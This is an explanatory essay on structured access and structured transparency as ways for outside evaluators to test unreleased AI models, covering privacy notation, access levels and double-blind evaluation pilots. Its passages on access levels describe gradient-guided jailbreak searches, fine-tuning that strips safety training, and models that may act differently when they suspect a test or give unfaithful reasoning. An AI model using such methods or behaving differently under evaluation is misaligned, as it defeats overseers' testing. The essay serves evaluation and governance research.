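# Structured access and structured transparency for the external scrutiny of AI models

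## What structured access and structured transparency mean

Structured access is a way of letting people use or study an AI model without giving them a copy of it. The developer (the company that trained the model and holds it) controls how people interact with the model, which limits what they can do and prevents them from copying or altering it to escape those limits. Structured transparency is a wider idea, which grew out of debates about surveillance and privacy, and means enforcing agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. AI governance researchers draw on both ideas when they ask how outsiders could test a model that its developer does not publish.

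Suppose an evaluator, meaning any outside person or body that tests a model, has written 400 unpublished questions on hazardous biology and wants to know how many of them a developer's unreleased model can answer. If the developer sends a copy of the model, the evaluator can run any test it likes, but it can also remove the safeguards, put the model to other uses or pass it on, and the developer can't take the copy back. If the developer sends nothing, the evaluator can't check anything, and everyone outside the company has to take the developer's word for what the model can do.

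Most real arrangements fall between full access and no access, usually closer to no access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators can often only send queries and read the outputs, that they receive little technical information, and that they have days rather than weeks to do their tests. Their main worry is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability, because developers rely partly on such results when deciding whether to release a model.

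### What there is to have access to

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, so developers guard the weights closely.

Several other quantities appear only while the model runs. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes as it processes an input. The model uses the last activations to compute logits, one score for each possible next token. The logarithm of token i's probability is z(i) − log Σ exp z(j), where z(i) is the token's logit and the sum runs over all tokens. An evaluator can use these log-probabilities to see how close the model came to a different answer, which the output text alone doesn't show.

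Gradients are numbers that give the effect of a small change in the weights or the input on some chosen measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal. Training computes gradients and moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the measure. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data. It can teach the model a new task or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

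"Access to a model" can mean many things. Usually, black-box access means only querying the model, grey-box access means seeing some of its internals, such as activations or log-probabilities, and white-box access means full use of the internals, including gradients and fine-tuning.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for a way of deploying AI systems safely. In Shevlane's definition, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with the system. This is meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from getting round that restriction by modifying or reproducing the system. The first aim achieves little without the second, because users could remove a safeguard by retraining the system.

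Two types of controls correspond to the aims. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and which of its capabilities are available. Some are built into the software, such as output filters, while others are part of the procedure for gaining access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses. It could remove medical text from the training data, but it could also vet users and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. The developer keeps the weights and training code private and defends its servers against theft. It may also cap the number of queries, since a user with enough of the model's outputs can train an imitation on them.

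Structured access relies on the idea that a model is both information and a tool. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and share, and on the right computer it is also a tool that can write essays or sort social media posts. Publishing the file gives people both, but a developer can instead let them use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The same idea applies outside AI. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order have to screen the orders, so that customers can benefit from the machine without anyone obtaining the materials for a weapon.

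Shevlane argues that publishing some information and holding back the dangerous part works for facts but not for know-how. A country can disclose how many warheads it has and keep other facts private. With a blueprint or a piece of software, there is no "sweet spot", no amount of information that allows the good uses and none of the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs its makers considered often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needs to produce text, but users could get a working chatbot by finding substitute code online. Shevlane grants that the people who took the trouble may have been more responsible than average, but calls this a very imprecise way of controlling use. He makes much the same point about GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that the company at first released only in smaller versions, which were worse at everything,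 including writing fake news.

Developers also cannot take information back once they have shared it, and its recipients can pass it on. This matters because developers are bad at forecasting what people will do with a new system. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary for a general audience, connects the point to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer who has only given people access to a system can restrict or end that access.

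The main example in both texts is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through a web page and an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send the model inputs and receive its outputs. OpenAI kept the weights and approved the users. It sorted uses into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords from a passage, forbidden ones, such as spam, and a middle group that it judged case by case. Because every query passed through its servers, it could watch for violations and cut off users. Companies could build products on the model, but OpenAI preferred narrow ones. Its documentation suggested that a chatbot confined to mathematics questions would probably be acceptable, but it did not want open-ended chatbots. Shevlane notes that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

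Researchers have tried to build such controls into models that run on the user's own machine. One method adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged until somebody edits them, and then performance collapses. Another trains the model to work well only with a secret key. Shevlane sees this approach as useful for systems that cannot count on a connection, such as self-driving cars, but calls it an uphill struggle because the developer can neither watch what happens nor be certain that a determined user will not break the protection. His standard case is therefore a model that stays on the developer's servers, and most later work on outside testing has kept to that case.

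The argument against partial disclosure concerns people who want to use the model, whereas an evaluator mostly wants facts about it, such as whether it can answer the 400 questions or whether it behaves differently when it has reason to suspect a test. Shevlane thinks such facts can be disclosed selectively. He therefore leaves room for outside researchers to run interpretability tests (analyses of how the model works inside) at arm's length on a private model, and he finds the techniques of structured transparency useful for this.

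### Structured transparency

The idea is older than its application to AI models. In a 2018 talk on surveillance, Ben Garfinkel used the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate sniffer dog, the officer learns whether there is a bomb and nothing else about the owner. The owner can also see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked, which makes it hard for the police to lie about the search. Real dogs make mistakes, and each false alarm leads the police to open an innocent person's bag, so the privacy this method offers depends on the dog's accuracy.

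Garfinkel's other examples use cryptography instead of a dog. To find someone who robbed three banks, police might collect the records of the phone towers near each bank, which cover tens of thousands of people, and search for a number that appears in all three sets. A protocol published in 2014 identifies the people who appear in all three sets without revealing anything about anyone else. The general technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

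Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, proposed the name "structured transparency". Andrew Trask and co-authors gave the fullest statement of the idea in 2020. In their definition, which Shevlane quotes, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it follows standards, set in advance, for who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. In short, "it enforces a desired information flow". Such a system need not involve computers. *Security without Dystopia*, a later essay by Drexler, counts Cold War arms control among the examples. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites a limited number of times and in agreed ways, so each learned what it needed about compliance while the other kept the rest of its secrets.

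Such arrangements take effort because information is awkward to share in part. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe four obstacles:

- The copy problem: once someone has a piece of information, no technical limit usually stops them from using it differently or passing it on. This is the trouble with sending the evaluator a copy of the model.
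- The bundling problem: the fact one wants to convey comes attached to others. A driver's licence shows a barman that a customer is old enough to drink, and also their height and eye colour. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would not help, since the barman could no longer tell whether it belonged to the person in front of him.
- The edit problem: whoever stores the information can change it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. Someone who receives an audited model, for example, may want proof that nobody has altered it since the audit.
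- The recursive oversight problem: a trusted third party can deal with the other obstacles, but it then knows more than anyone and could itself misuse what it knows. Who watches the watchers?

The 2020 version of the framework named copying, bundling and recursive oversight as the three fundamental problems. The 2024 revision treats the copy problem as the basic one and the others as amplifying it. It also adds a further amplifying problem, the edit problem, and renames recursive oversight "recursive enforcement". The two names seem to mean the same thing, and Bluemke and colleagues use both in the same text.

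The framework addresses these obstacles with five properties that an exchange of information can have. The same authors explain the properties by comparing the exchange to sending a letter, where the letter is the data and sending it is the computation.

| Component | What it secures | In the case of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A computation can use information without those who run it, or the other parties, seeing that information | The envelope |
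| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work out more about the inputs than the parties agreed | Leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter |
| Input verification | Proof that what went into a computation came from the stated source and is the stated thing | The signature |
| Output verification | Proof that the stated computation is the one that took place | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Rules and mechanisms that settle who can permit, change or stop the exchange | A safe with a combination lock, which only the recipient can open |

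The comparison to a sealed letter works well for privacy and less well for output verification. The seal can show only that the letter arrived unchanged, but the evaluator needs to verify a computation. They need to know that the developer put all 400 questions to the model and returned its actual outputs.

Not every exchange needs all five properties, and they can conflict. A sealed envelope protects the sender but stops the recipient from checking the contents before opening it. With paper documents, checking a fact usually means seeing more than that fact, as the barman does. Bluemke and colleagues hope cryptographic methods can break this link, for instance by letting a customer prove they are above the drinking age without revealing their name, address or date of birth. An auditor with such tools could confirm that a test ran correctly and learn nothing beyond its result, which would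 also ease the problem of overseeing the auditor. A system for spying on citizens could have all five properties and enforce its rules perfectly, so having them doesn't make the agreed rules good.

### Where the two ideas part

According to Shevlane, structured transparency governs what somebody knows about an AI system, while structured access also governs what they can do with it. A user of GPT-3 might learn nothing secret about the model and still use it to produce spam, which use controls are meant to prevent. The two concepts overlap, since the 2020 definition of structured transparency already covers what people may do with their knowledge, but structured access adds control over a tool that people can use without knowing how it works.

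In another respect, structured transparency is broader than structured access. Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, protects the world and the developer against the user but doesn't require any protection for the user. Shevlane does raise user privacy as an open question, but a developer could meet his definition while reading all of an evaluator's questions and secretly substituting a different model for the one under test. The five components of structured transparency apply to every party in an exchange, so they also cover the evaluator's need to keep questions private and to verify which model is being tested. This is a large advantage for outside testing, and it explains why people who began with structured access often borrow from structured transparency.

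### From public deployment to outside scrutiny

In 2022, the typical user Shevlane had in mind was a customer or a company building a product. He also discussed researchers, and pointed to work on GPT-3 that needed only the ordinary interface, such as a test of how truthful its answers were. He wanted developers to offer researchers special logins with deeper access than customers get, and copies of the model from earlier stages of its training. He suggested these as improvements to a deployment scheme meant mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

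In 2023, the emphasis shifted towards external scrutiny. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, responded to the complaint that developers were now keeping their best models closed, to the detriment of outside research. They recast structured access as a way of giving researchers "minimal sufficient access" and tried to determine how much access that would be. That same year, Bluemke and colleagues listed external scrutiny first among their uses for structured transparency in AI. They agreed that publishing a model would let anyone examine it, but gave three reasons why a developer might still refuse. The developer would lose its commercial edge, would no longer be able to see or prevent misuse, and would be making a decision alone that affects everybody. Controlled access avoids these problems, but the developer still decides who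 gets access, and critics object to this concentration of power.

Since then the debate has turned to who should get access and how much. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes privileged structured access for academics, who have the expertise and independence to examine industry's models, and considers how such programmes can avoid favouring institutions that are already well placed. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly warns that a developer who admits only experts in a few priority fields may shut out contributions that nobody foresaw. By 2026 the discussion had reached security institutions, with a paper from RUSI (2026), the British defence and security think tank, on access to closed models before and after release. It covers access for evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not for government regulators.

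The meaning of structured access has shifted with what it is compared to. Shevlane compared it with open publication, which made it a restriction. Charnock and colleagues compare it with the bare querying that evaluators usually get, and describe it as controlled access through interfaces that allow more than this while still protecting against misuse. A developer and an evaluator can therefore both ask for structured access when one wants to limit access and the other wants to expand it. The leading example in 2022 was GPT-3's interface, which in its plainest form took inputs and returned text. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues use, this would count as black-box access, the lowest of three levels.

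## Listing what each side must learn and must not learn

Before a developer and an evaluator can agree on how deep the access should go, each must list what it needs to learn and what it needs to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) offer a notation for these lists in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They use it to define the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private.

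### Private sets and required sets

The model's owner, M, knows a set of things I_M, and the evaluator, E, knows a set I_E, which may overlap with I_M. Each party also has a private set, P_M or P_E, containing what it knows and wants to keep from the other. Privacy holds as long as P_M ∩ I_E and P_E ∩ I_M are both empty. Each party also has a required set. R_E contains what the evaluator needs from the owner for the test, and R_M contains what the owner needs from the evaluator.

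There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty, meaning the evaluator needs something the developer wants to keep private, or if P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, meaning the developer needs something the evaluator wants to keep private. If both are non-empty, the problem is mutual. (Bucknall and colleagues appear to swap the two parties when they explain the first formula in words, but the formula fits their definitions.) Under these definitions, the parties can resolve an overlap only by changing what is on the lists. If the evaluator receives an item in P_M ∩ R_E, the item enters I_E and the developer has lost a secret. If the evaluator doesn't receive it, the test goes ahead without something it needs.

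"Information" here includes facts, know-how, and access to things such as models and datasets. It also includes assurances, for example that a secret has stayed secret or that the other side's reports are accurate.

Public material can't cause a privacy problem, because nobody has a reason to keep it private. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried a test in which neither would see the other's material, but the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public biology dataset. The trial used PySyft, a software library from the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* therefore describes the trial as useful practice and dates the real achievement to 2026, when both sides had private material to protect.

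### What goes on the lists

Developers most need to keep their models' weights secret. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and note that more and more statements treat weight security as a national security matter. Developers must also protect activations, insofar as someone could use them to reconstruct the model. Architecture, meaning the type, number and size of a model's layers, is worth hiding because better designs save money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. OpenAI left architectural details out of its GPT-4 report and gave competition as a reason. Developers guard their training methods and their procedures for generating answers for the same reason. Training data is expensive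 to collect and may contain personal material, and disclosing it may invite copyright claims.

A developer may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model it has submitted. The version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best, so the developer has a motive to submit the first and sell the second. Details of safeguards are sensitive because they help people get around those safeguards.

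The evaluator's needs conflict with almost every item on this list. It needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done, and comparing the versions with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards achieve. For monitoring after release, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning). Charnock and colleagues infer that a full risk assessment probably needs the same. They also cite AEF-1, a 2025 standard that recommends giving evaluators the system prompts (standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's own test results and any weaknesses the developer knows of.

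Evaluators want log-probabilities and model internals so they can run more precise or more powerful tests, and they need some knowledge of the training data to interpret what they find. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive once one learns that people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which the model may have trained on.

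Evaluators keep their questions secret. If the questions get into a model's training data, later scores will no longer show whether the model can handle anything new, and questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. Methods and metrics also need protection. If a developer knows that the evaluator will score a content filter only on the share of harmful messages it catches, the developer can raise the score by blocking more messages of every kind. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

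Developers need assurances in return. Outside testers often work under a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not penalise them for breaking its normal terms of use. The developer wants to know that they are staying within the safe harbour and storing whatever they receive securely.

How much an evaluator should keep secret is debatable. After an audit by ARC, the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that developers can provide much of this help by telling the evaluator more about the model, and that some duplicated work is acceptable for the sake of independence. In response to people who want evaluations open to public scrutiny, they suggest accrediting evaluators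 and keeping secret only what the sensitivity of the subject requires. Secrecy seems right for hazardous biology, but the case for it is weaker for a test of political bias, for example, where the public has more reason to inspect the questions.

### The lists for the 400 questions

Suppose each of the evaluator's 400 biology questions has four possible answers, one of them correct, and the answer key is as secret as the questions. The evaluator wants to know how many the model answers correctly when it doesn't refuse. The developer wants the score before it decides whether to release the model, and it wants to keep control of the weights, the design and the unsafeguarded version.

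With the log-probabilities of the four options, an evaluator can get the probability that the model picks the right answer from a single query per question. Sampling ten answers to each of the 400 questions would take 4,000 queries, and for a question the model gets right half the time, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The components of structured transparency then apply item by item:

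| Item | Holder | Who needs it, and for what | Component that protects or proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | The evaluator needs the test to run on them but doesn't need to see them | Input privacy |
| Version without safeguards | Developer | The evaluator, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Input privacy; flow governance, for who may query it and until when |
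| Version identity | Developer | The evaluator, to know which model the score describes | Input verification |
| Architecture and training methods | Developer | The evaluator, to explain unexpected results | Output privacy, since answers can give them away |
| Training data | Developer | The evaluator, to find out whether it contains the questions or close copies | Input privacy for the data; output privacy for the findings |
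| Log-probabilities | Developer | The evaluator, to score precisely with few queries | Output privacy |
| The 400 questions and the key | Evaluator | The model has to process the questions, but nobody at the developer needs to read them | Input privacy; output privacy, since the answers hint at the questions |
| Scoring method | Evaluator | The developer, to judge whether the score is fair | Input privacy; output verification, that the evaluator used the method it declared |
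| What the evaluator is running | Evaluator | The developer, to know that the test stays within the agreed terms | Input verification, that the questions are of the agreed kind; flow governance, for approval |
| The score | Nobody, until the test ends | Both | Output verification; flow governance, for who receives it |

Bluemke and colleagues proposed much of this mapping in 2023. They add that flow governance can spread control to outside parties such as funding bodies, so that a sensitive model is available only when several of them agree. They discuss input privacy mainly as protection for the developer, but evaluators need it just as much to protect their questions.

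Verification matters most where somebody would gain by cheating. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) consider a company that analyses data from household electricity meters. They think verifying the readings and the computation is probably unnecessary, because nobody involved gains by falsifying either. A test of hazardous capabilities is different, because a low score may clear the way for a release, which benefits the developer.

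### Asking for less

Many of the conflicts in the table disappear when the party that needs information asks for something narrower. The clearest case is version identity, where an evaluator needs to tell later whether the released model is the one it tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an arbitrary identifier would do, as long as each version has its own. If the evaluator asks for this identifier instead of a description of the model's architecture and training, which is in P_M, then R_E no longer overlaps with P_M on this point, because the identifier has no content worth hiding. The identifier is of little use if the developer can attach it to any model, however, and proving that it is attached to the right one is a separate task.

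The developer's demand for assurance is another bundling problem, like the driver's licence. Bucknall and colleagues concede that developers may have no explicit need to read the evaluator's questions. If R_M contains only the assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the terms, then strictly speaking P_E ∩ R_M is empty and there is no mutual problem. The conflict appears because developers usually get that assurance by watching everything the evaluator does, which includes reading the questions. A narrower request might cover the number of queries, the subject of the questions and a ban on fine-tuning.

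For training data, the evaluator could ask how many of its 400 questions, or close copies of them, are in the dataset instead of asking to see the dataset. Outsiders can do some of this work without taking the data away. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a project with EleutherAI, an AI research group, that used OpenMined's software to investigate a non-public training dataset while it stayed on EleutherAI's servers. Bucknall and colleagues warn, however, that looking up particular items is probably not enough for an auditor who wants to find all the harmful content in a dataset, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look up.

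The same difficulty limits narrowing in general. In the extreme case each side learns only the final result, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to guarantee through special hardware. But if the evaluator learns only that the model got 143 of 400 questions right, it can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused, or misread the format of the questions, as it could by reading the answers. Narrow requests work well when the evaluator can state its questions beforehand, but badly for exploration, which is most likely to reveal unexpected dangers.

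### When a component is missing

Suppose that the developer and the evaluator achieve perfect input privacy, so that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator receives a score of 143. If the developer had loaded a smaller model, or the version that refuses questions about pathogens, the score would still look plausible and the evaluator could not detect the switch. Secrecy makes this kind of cheating easier because the evaluator cannot inspect the model and become suspicious. Output verification can fail even with the right model loaded, because the developer's software could ask it only 100 of the questions, or cut its reasoning short, and still return a score as if it had run the full test.

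An arrangement can also fully protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow for OpenMined's software in which a researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher receives the answers and learns nothing else about the owner's systems. This suits a researcher whose questions are no secret, but the developer knows exactly what is being run, so it would see all 400 biology questions before the test began. Ordinary testing through the developer's interface also exposes the questions to the developer. Some developers promise customers that they will store no data, but Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that the developer keeps it.

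In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that in such tests either the evaluator used to hand over its prompts or the developer used to hand over its weights. Their pilot at Google DeepMind tried to avoid both. Its technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), gives a real list to compare with the invented one. Google brought the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the code that runs the model. The evaluators, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, brought unpublished prompts. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve, held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

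Code was difficult to handle. Each side's code can contain trade secrets, but the other side wants to read it to make sure it won't send data out. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. This again reduces what each side must learn, from the code itself to whether it can leak data. In practice, rewriting Gemini to meet this condition took too much engineering, so some of Google's code remained outside the check, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, the signed statement of which software the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google to some extent to keep their secrets hidden from it.

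The same procedure raises a question of flow governance. The party that launches the enclave gets one special power, the ability to switch it off. If that party could also see the scores as they came in, it could end a test that was going badly. The parties choose beforehand who receives the result, and they would do well to also agree then on what happens if a test stops halfway.

### What the notation leaves out

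Bucknall and colleagues use their sets only to make a definition precise, and the sets are too coarse to specify the terms of a real test. An item is either in P_M or outside it, and the evaluator either has it or doesn't, but most secrets can leak partially. For example, an evaluator might learn roughly how large a model is without learning its exact size. The sets also don't account for time. A developer may mind less about disclosing a design two years later, and an evaluator might publish its questions once it has retired them.

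A more serious gap in the condition that P_M ∩ I_E is empty is that it covers what the evaluator has received but not what it can infer. Trask and colleagues use the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. A single comparison reveals little. But if one of them knows that the other has less than $1,048,576, and can repeat the comparison with invented balances, each answer halves the range, and after 20 comparisons he knows the other's balance to the dollar. He learns this even though both had agreed to that kind of answer and the balance itself was never shared.

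Similarly, an attacker with enough of a model's output scores can compute the width of its internal layers, which is why log-probabilities count as sensitive even though no single one is a secret. One fix is to replace I_E with everything the evaluator could derive from it, and to require that this larger set contain nothing private. This detects the final disclosure but still treats the first 19 comparisons as harmless.

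A budget handles this better. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes a project in which four outside researchers queried records of how people used LinkedIn's and DailyMotion's recommender systems. The queries were protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the answers reveal little about any one person. The data owner set a limit on the total leakage, and the software enforced it. For the 400 questions, the equivalent would be a list entry that sets one limit for all the evaluator's queries together.

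The notation also leaves out the people in those records, because it covers only two parties. According to *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, testing a lending system for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. The applicants are neither M nor E, so the developer and evaluator could satisfy their own lists and still expose the applicants' data. Such a test therefore needs another list, of what neither party may learn about anyone else.

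## Choosing the depth of access, from queries to weights

Once both sides have written their lists, they have to agree on how deeply the evaluator may access the model. The options can be roughly ordered by depth, from sending text and reading the reply to holding the weights. Deeper access lets the evaluator answer more questions and usually puts more of the developer's secrets at risk. Bucknall and Trager's aim of "minimal sufficient access" therefore means giving the evaluator only as much access as it needs to answer the question at hand.

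### Queries and replies

The simplest form of access is sampling, in which the evaluator sends a prompt and gets back the text the model generates. Through an API, the evaluator can automate this and put all 400 biology questions to the model many times. A setting called the temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the model picks token i with probability exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where z(i) is the token's logit. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. An evaluator who can't raise the temperature may see the same answer every time and miss others that the model sometimes gives.

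*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the system, work whatever its internal design, and are easy to repeat. The paper also holds that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the evaluator tests the version that users will get and the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one.

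Queries are also better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) points out that an evaluator can prove a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are no failures without further assumptions about the model.

Even query access carries security risks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper on closed models, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated each type of access against a list of such risks. They rated query access as a medium risk for model theft, because a user can train an imitation on the replies, and as a high risk for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. They call the ratings indicative and based them on published research and incidents and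 on workshops with experts, in a project that Google supported. Query access also exposes the evaluator, because the developer's servers receive every question the evaluator sends.

The next level of access allows the same queries on a model with fewer safeguards. Developers usually have two kinds of safeguard, and an evaluator may need to ask about each. Classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous prompts or replies, and the developer can switch them off. Refusals come from the model's own training, so the developer has to supply another version, often called helpful-only, that never went through that training. This gives the evaluator a model that will help with almost anything. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

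An evaluator can also ask to see the model's full chain of thought, since some services return only a summary. This helps the evaluator tell a model that lacks a fact from one that misread the question or decided not to answer. The text is useful evidence, but it may not be a true record. Casper and colleagues note that when language models explain their decisions on request, the explanations tend not to match how the models reached them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) also warn in *Position Paper* that releasing the chain of thought might make a model easier to jailbreak.

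### Scores behind the reply

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities or logits sends an ordinary prompt and gets back scores for the possible next tokens along with the text. Suppose the model gives the wrong option A a probability of 0.45 on one question and the correct option B 0.40. At temperature zero it answers A every time, and an evaluator who sees only text would conclude that it doesn't know the answer. The scores show that a small change in the wording of the question could change its answer to B.

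This works less well for models that reason before they answer. The probability of a correct answer is Σ P(r) P(correct | r), where r is a piece of reasoning and the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might have written. One query gives the scores that follow one piece of reasoning, so the evaluator still has to sample several. Scores mainly expose the model's architecture.

### Fine-tuning

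For fine-tuning, the evaluator sends the developer a set of examples, each with the reply it wants, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them on its own servers. The evaluator can query the retrained copy but doesn't receive its weights. This lets it find out what somebody could get from the model with a modest amount of extra training, which matters if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or somebody might steal it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training.

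Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary case, the loss is L = −Σ log p(y), summed over the tokens y of the desired replies, so it falls as the model gives those replies a higher probability. A service may also let the evaluator write its own loss, such as L + λD, where D measures how far the model's behaviour on unrelated text has drifted from the original and λ sets how heavily to penalise the drift. This would help the evaluator show that a change in the biology score didn't come from disrupting the model in general. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

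An evaluator of hazardous capabilities needs fine-tuning without the usual filters on training data, because those filters would reject the dangerous examples that the test requires. The resulting copy of the model is stored on the developer's servers with few or no safeguards, so the developer has to keep it apart from the service that customers use and delete it afterwards. The training examples also show the developer what the evaluator is looking for.

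### Reading and altering the internals

To read activations, the evaluator sends an input and specifies which part of the model to look at. The evaluator gets back the values computed there, or the result of some calculation on them. A common calculation is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some property of the input or of the model's answer. The simplest probe computes w·a + b, where a is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and predicts that the property is present if the result is above zero.

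Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator might worry that a model answers differently depending on whether a user says they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the evaluator can look for examples and treat finding none as evidence that the model doesn't do this. With access to activations, the evaluator can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numerical values. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to adapt its answers. This is stronger evidence, although the classifiers might have failed only because they were weak.

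The developer need not show the values. Bucknall and Trager note that someone can train a probe on activations without seeing them, so a server could run the probe and return only its output. The researchers they interviewed in 2023 disagreed about how much this would hide. One thought it possible to map which parts of a model do what without knowing any of the numbers. Another thought any such tool would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the layers.

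Providing gradients requires more from the developer, because the server has to work backwards through the model from a chosen result. The evaluator sends an input and a measure, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help, and the server returns how much a small change to each number in the input would affect that measure. The evaluator can use this to search for jailbreaks. Text comes in whole tokens, so the evaluator can't change a word slightly. They use the gradients to choose replacement tokens that are likely to raise the probability, test the best candidates, keep the winner and repeat. These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would be very unlikely to think of.

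An evaluator without access to gradients can sometimes approximate them. For an image model, it can change one pixel value at a time and measure how the output changes. With 1,000 pixel values this takes 1,001 queries, whereas a single backward pass gives all 1,000 slopes. The evaluator can also develop an attack on a model with public weights and try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

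At the next level of access, the evaluator changes the model's internals while the model runs. It might set one component to zero or to its average value (ablation) and see whether the model stops refusing requests. Or it might copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Changing an internal pattern shows whether it causes a behaviour, whereas reading it shows only that the two occur together. Bucknall and Trager point out that the evaluator may not need to see what it changes, because ablating a component can be informative even if its original values stay secret.

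Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest type of access. They rate it high on four of their eight risk categories (manipulating the model, bypassing its safeguards, weaponising it and keeping access after the agreed period). They rate reading the internals high on two categories and querying high on one. Their ranking is harder to apply because they count fine-tuning as writing. An ablation that lasts for one run leaves the model as it was, while fine-tuning produces an altered model that somebody could go on using.

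### White-box methods without the weights

At the deepest level of access, the developer sends the evaluator the weights. The evaluator can then use every method above on its own computers, without the developer seeing its queries. This is the only level of access that the developer can't take back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

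Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can get nearly all the benefits of white-box access without the risk of the weights leaking, through what they call *de facto* white-box access. The evaluator submits a white-box algorithm, such as a gradient search or a probe, and the developer runs it on the real model, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. In their comparison of evaluation techniques across types of access, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. Their example of an existing service was OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5, where users ran an algorithm that changed the weights without seeing them.

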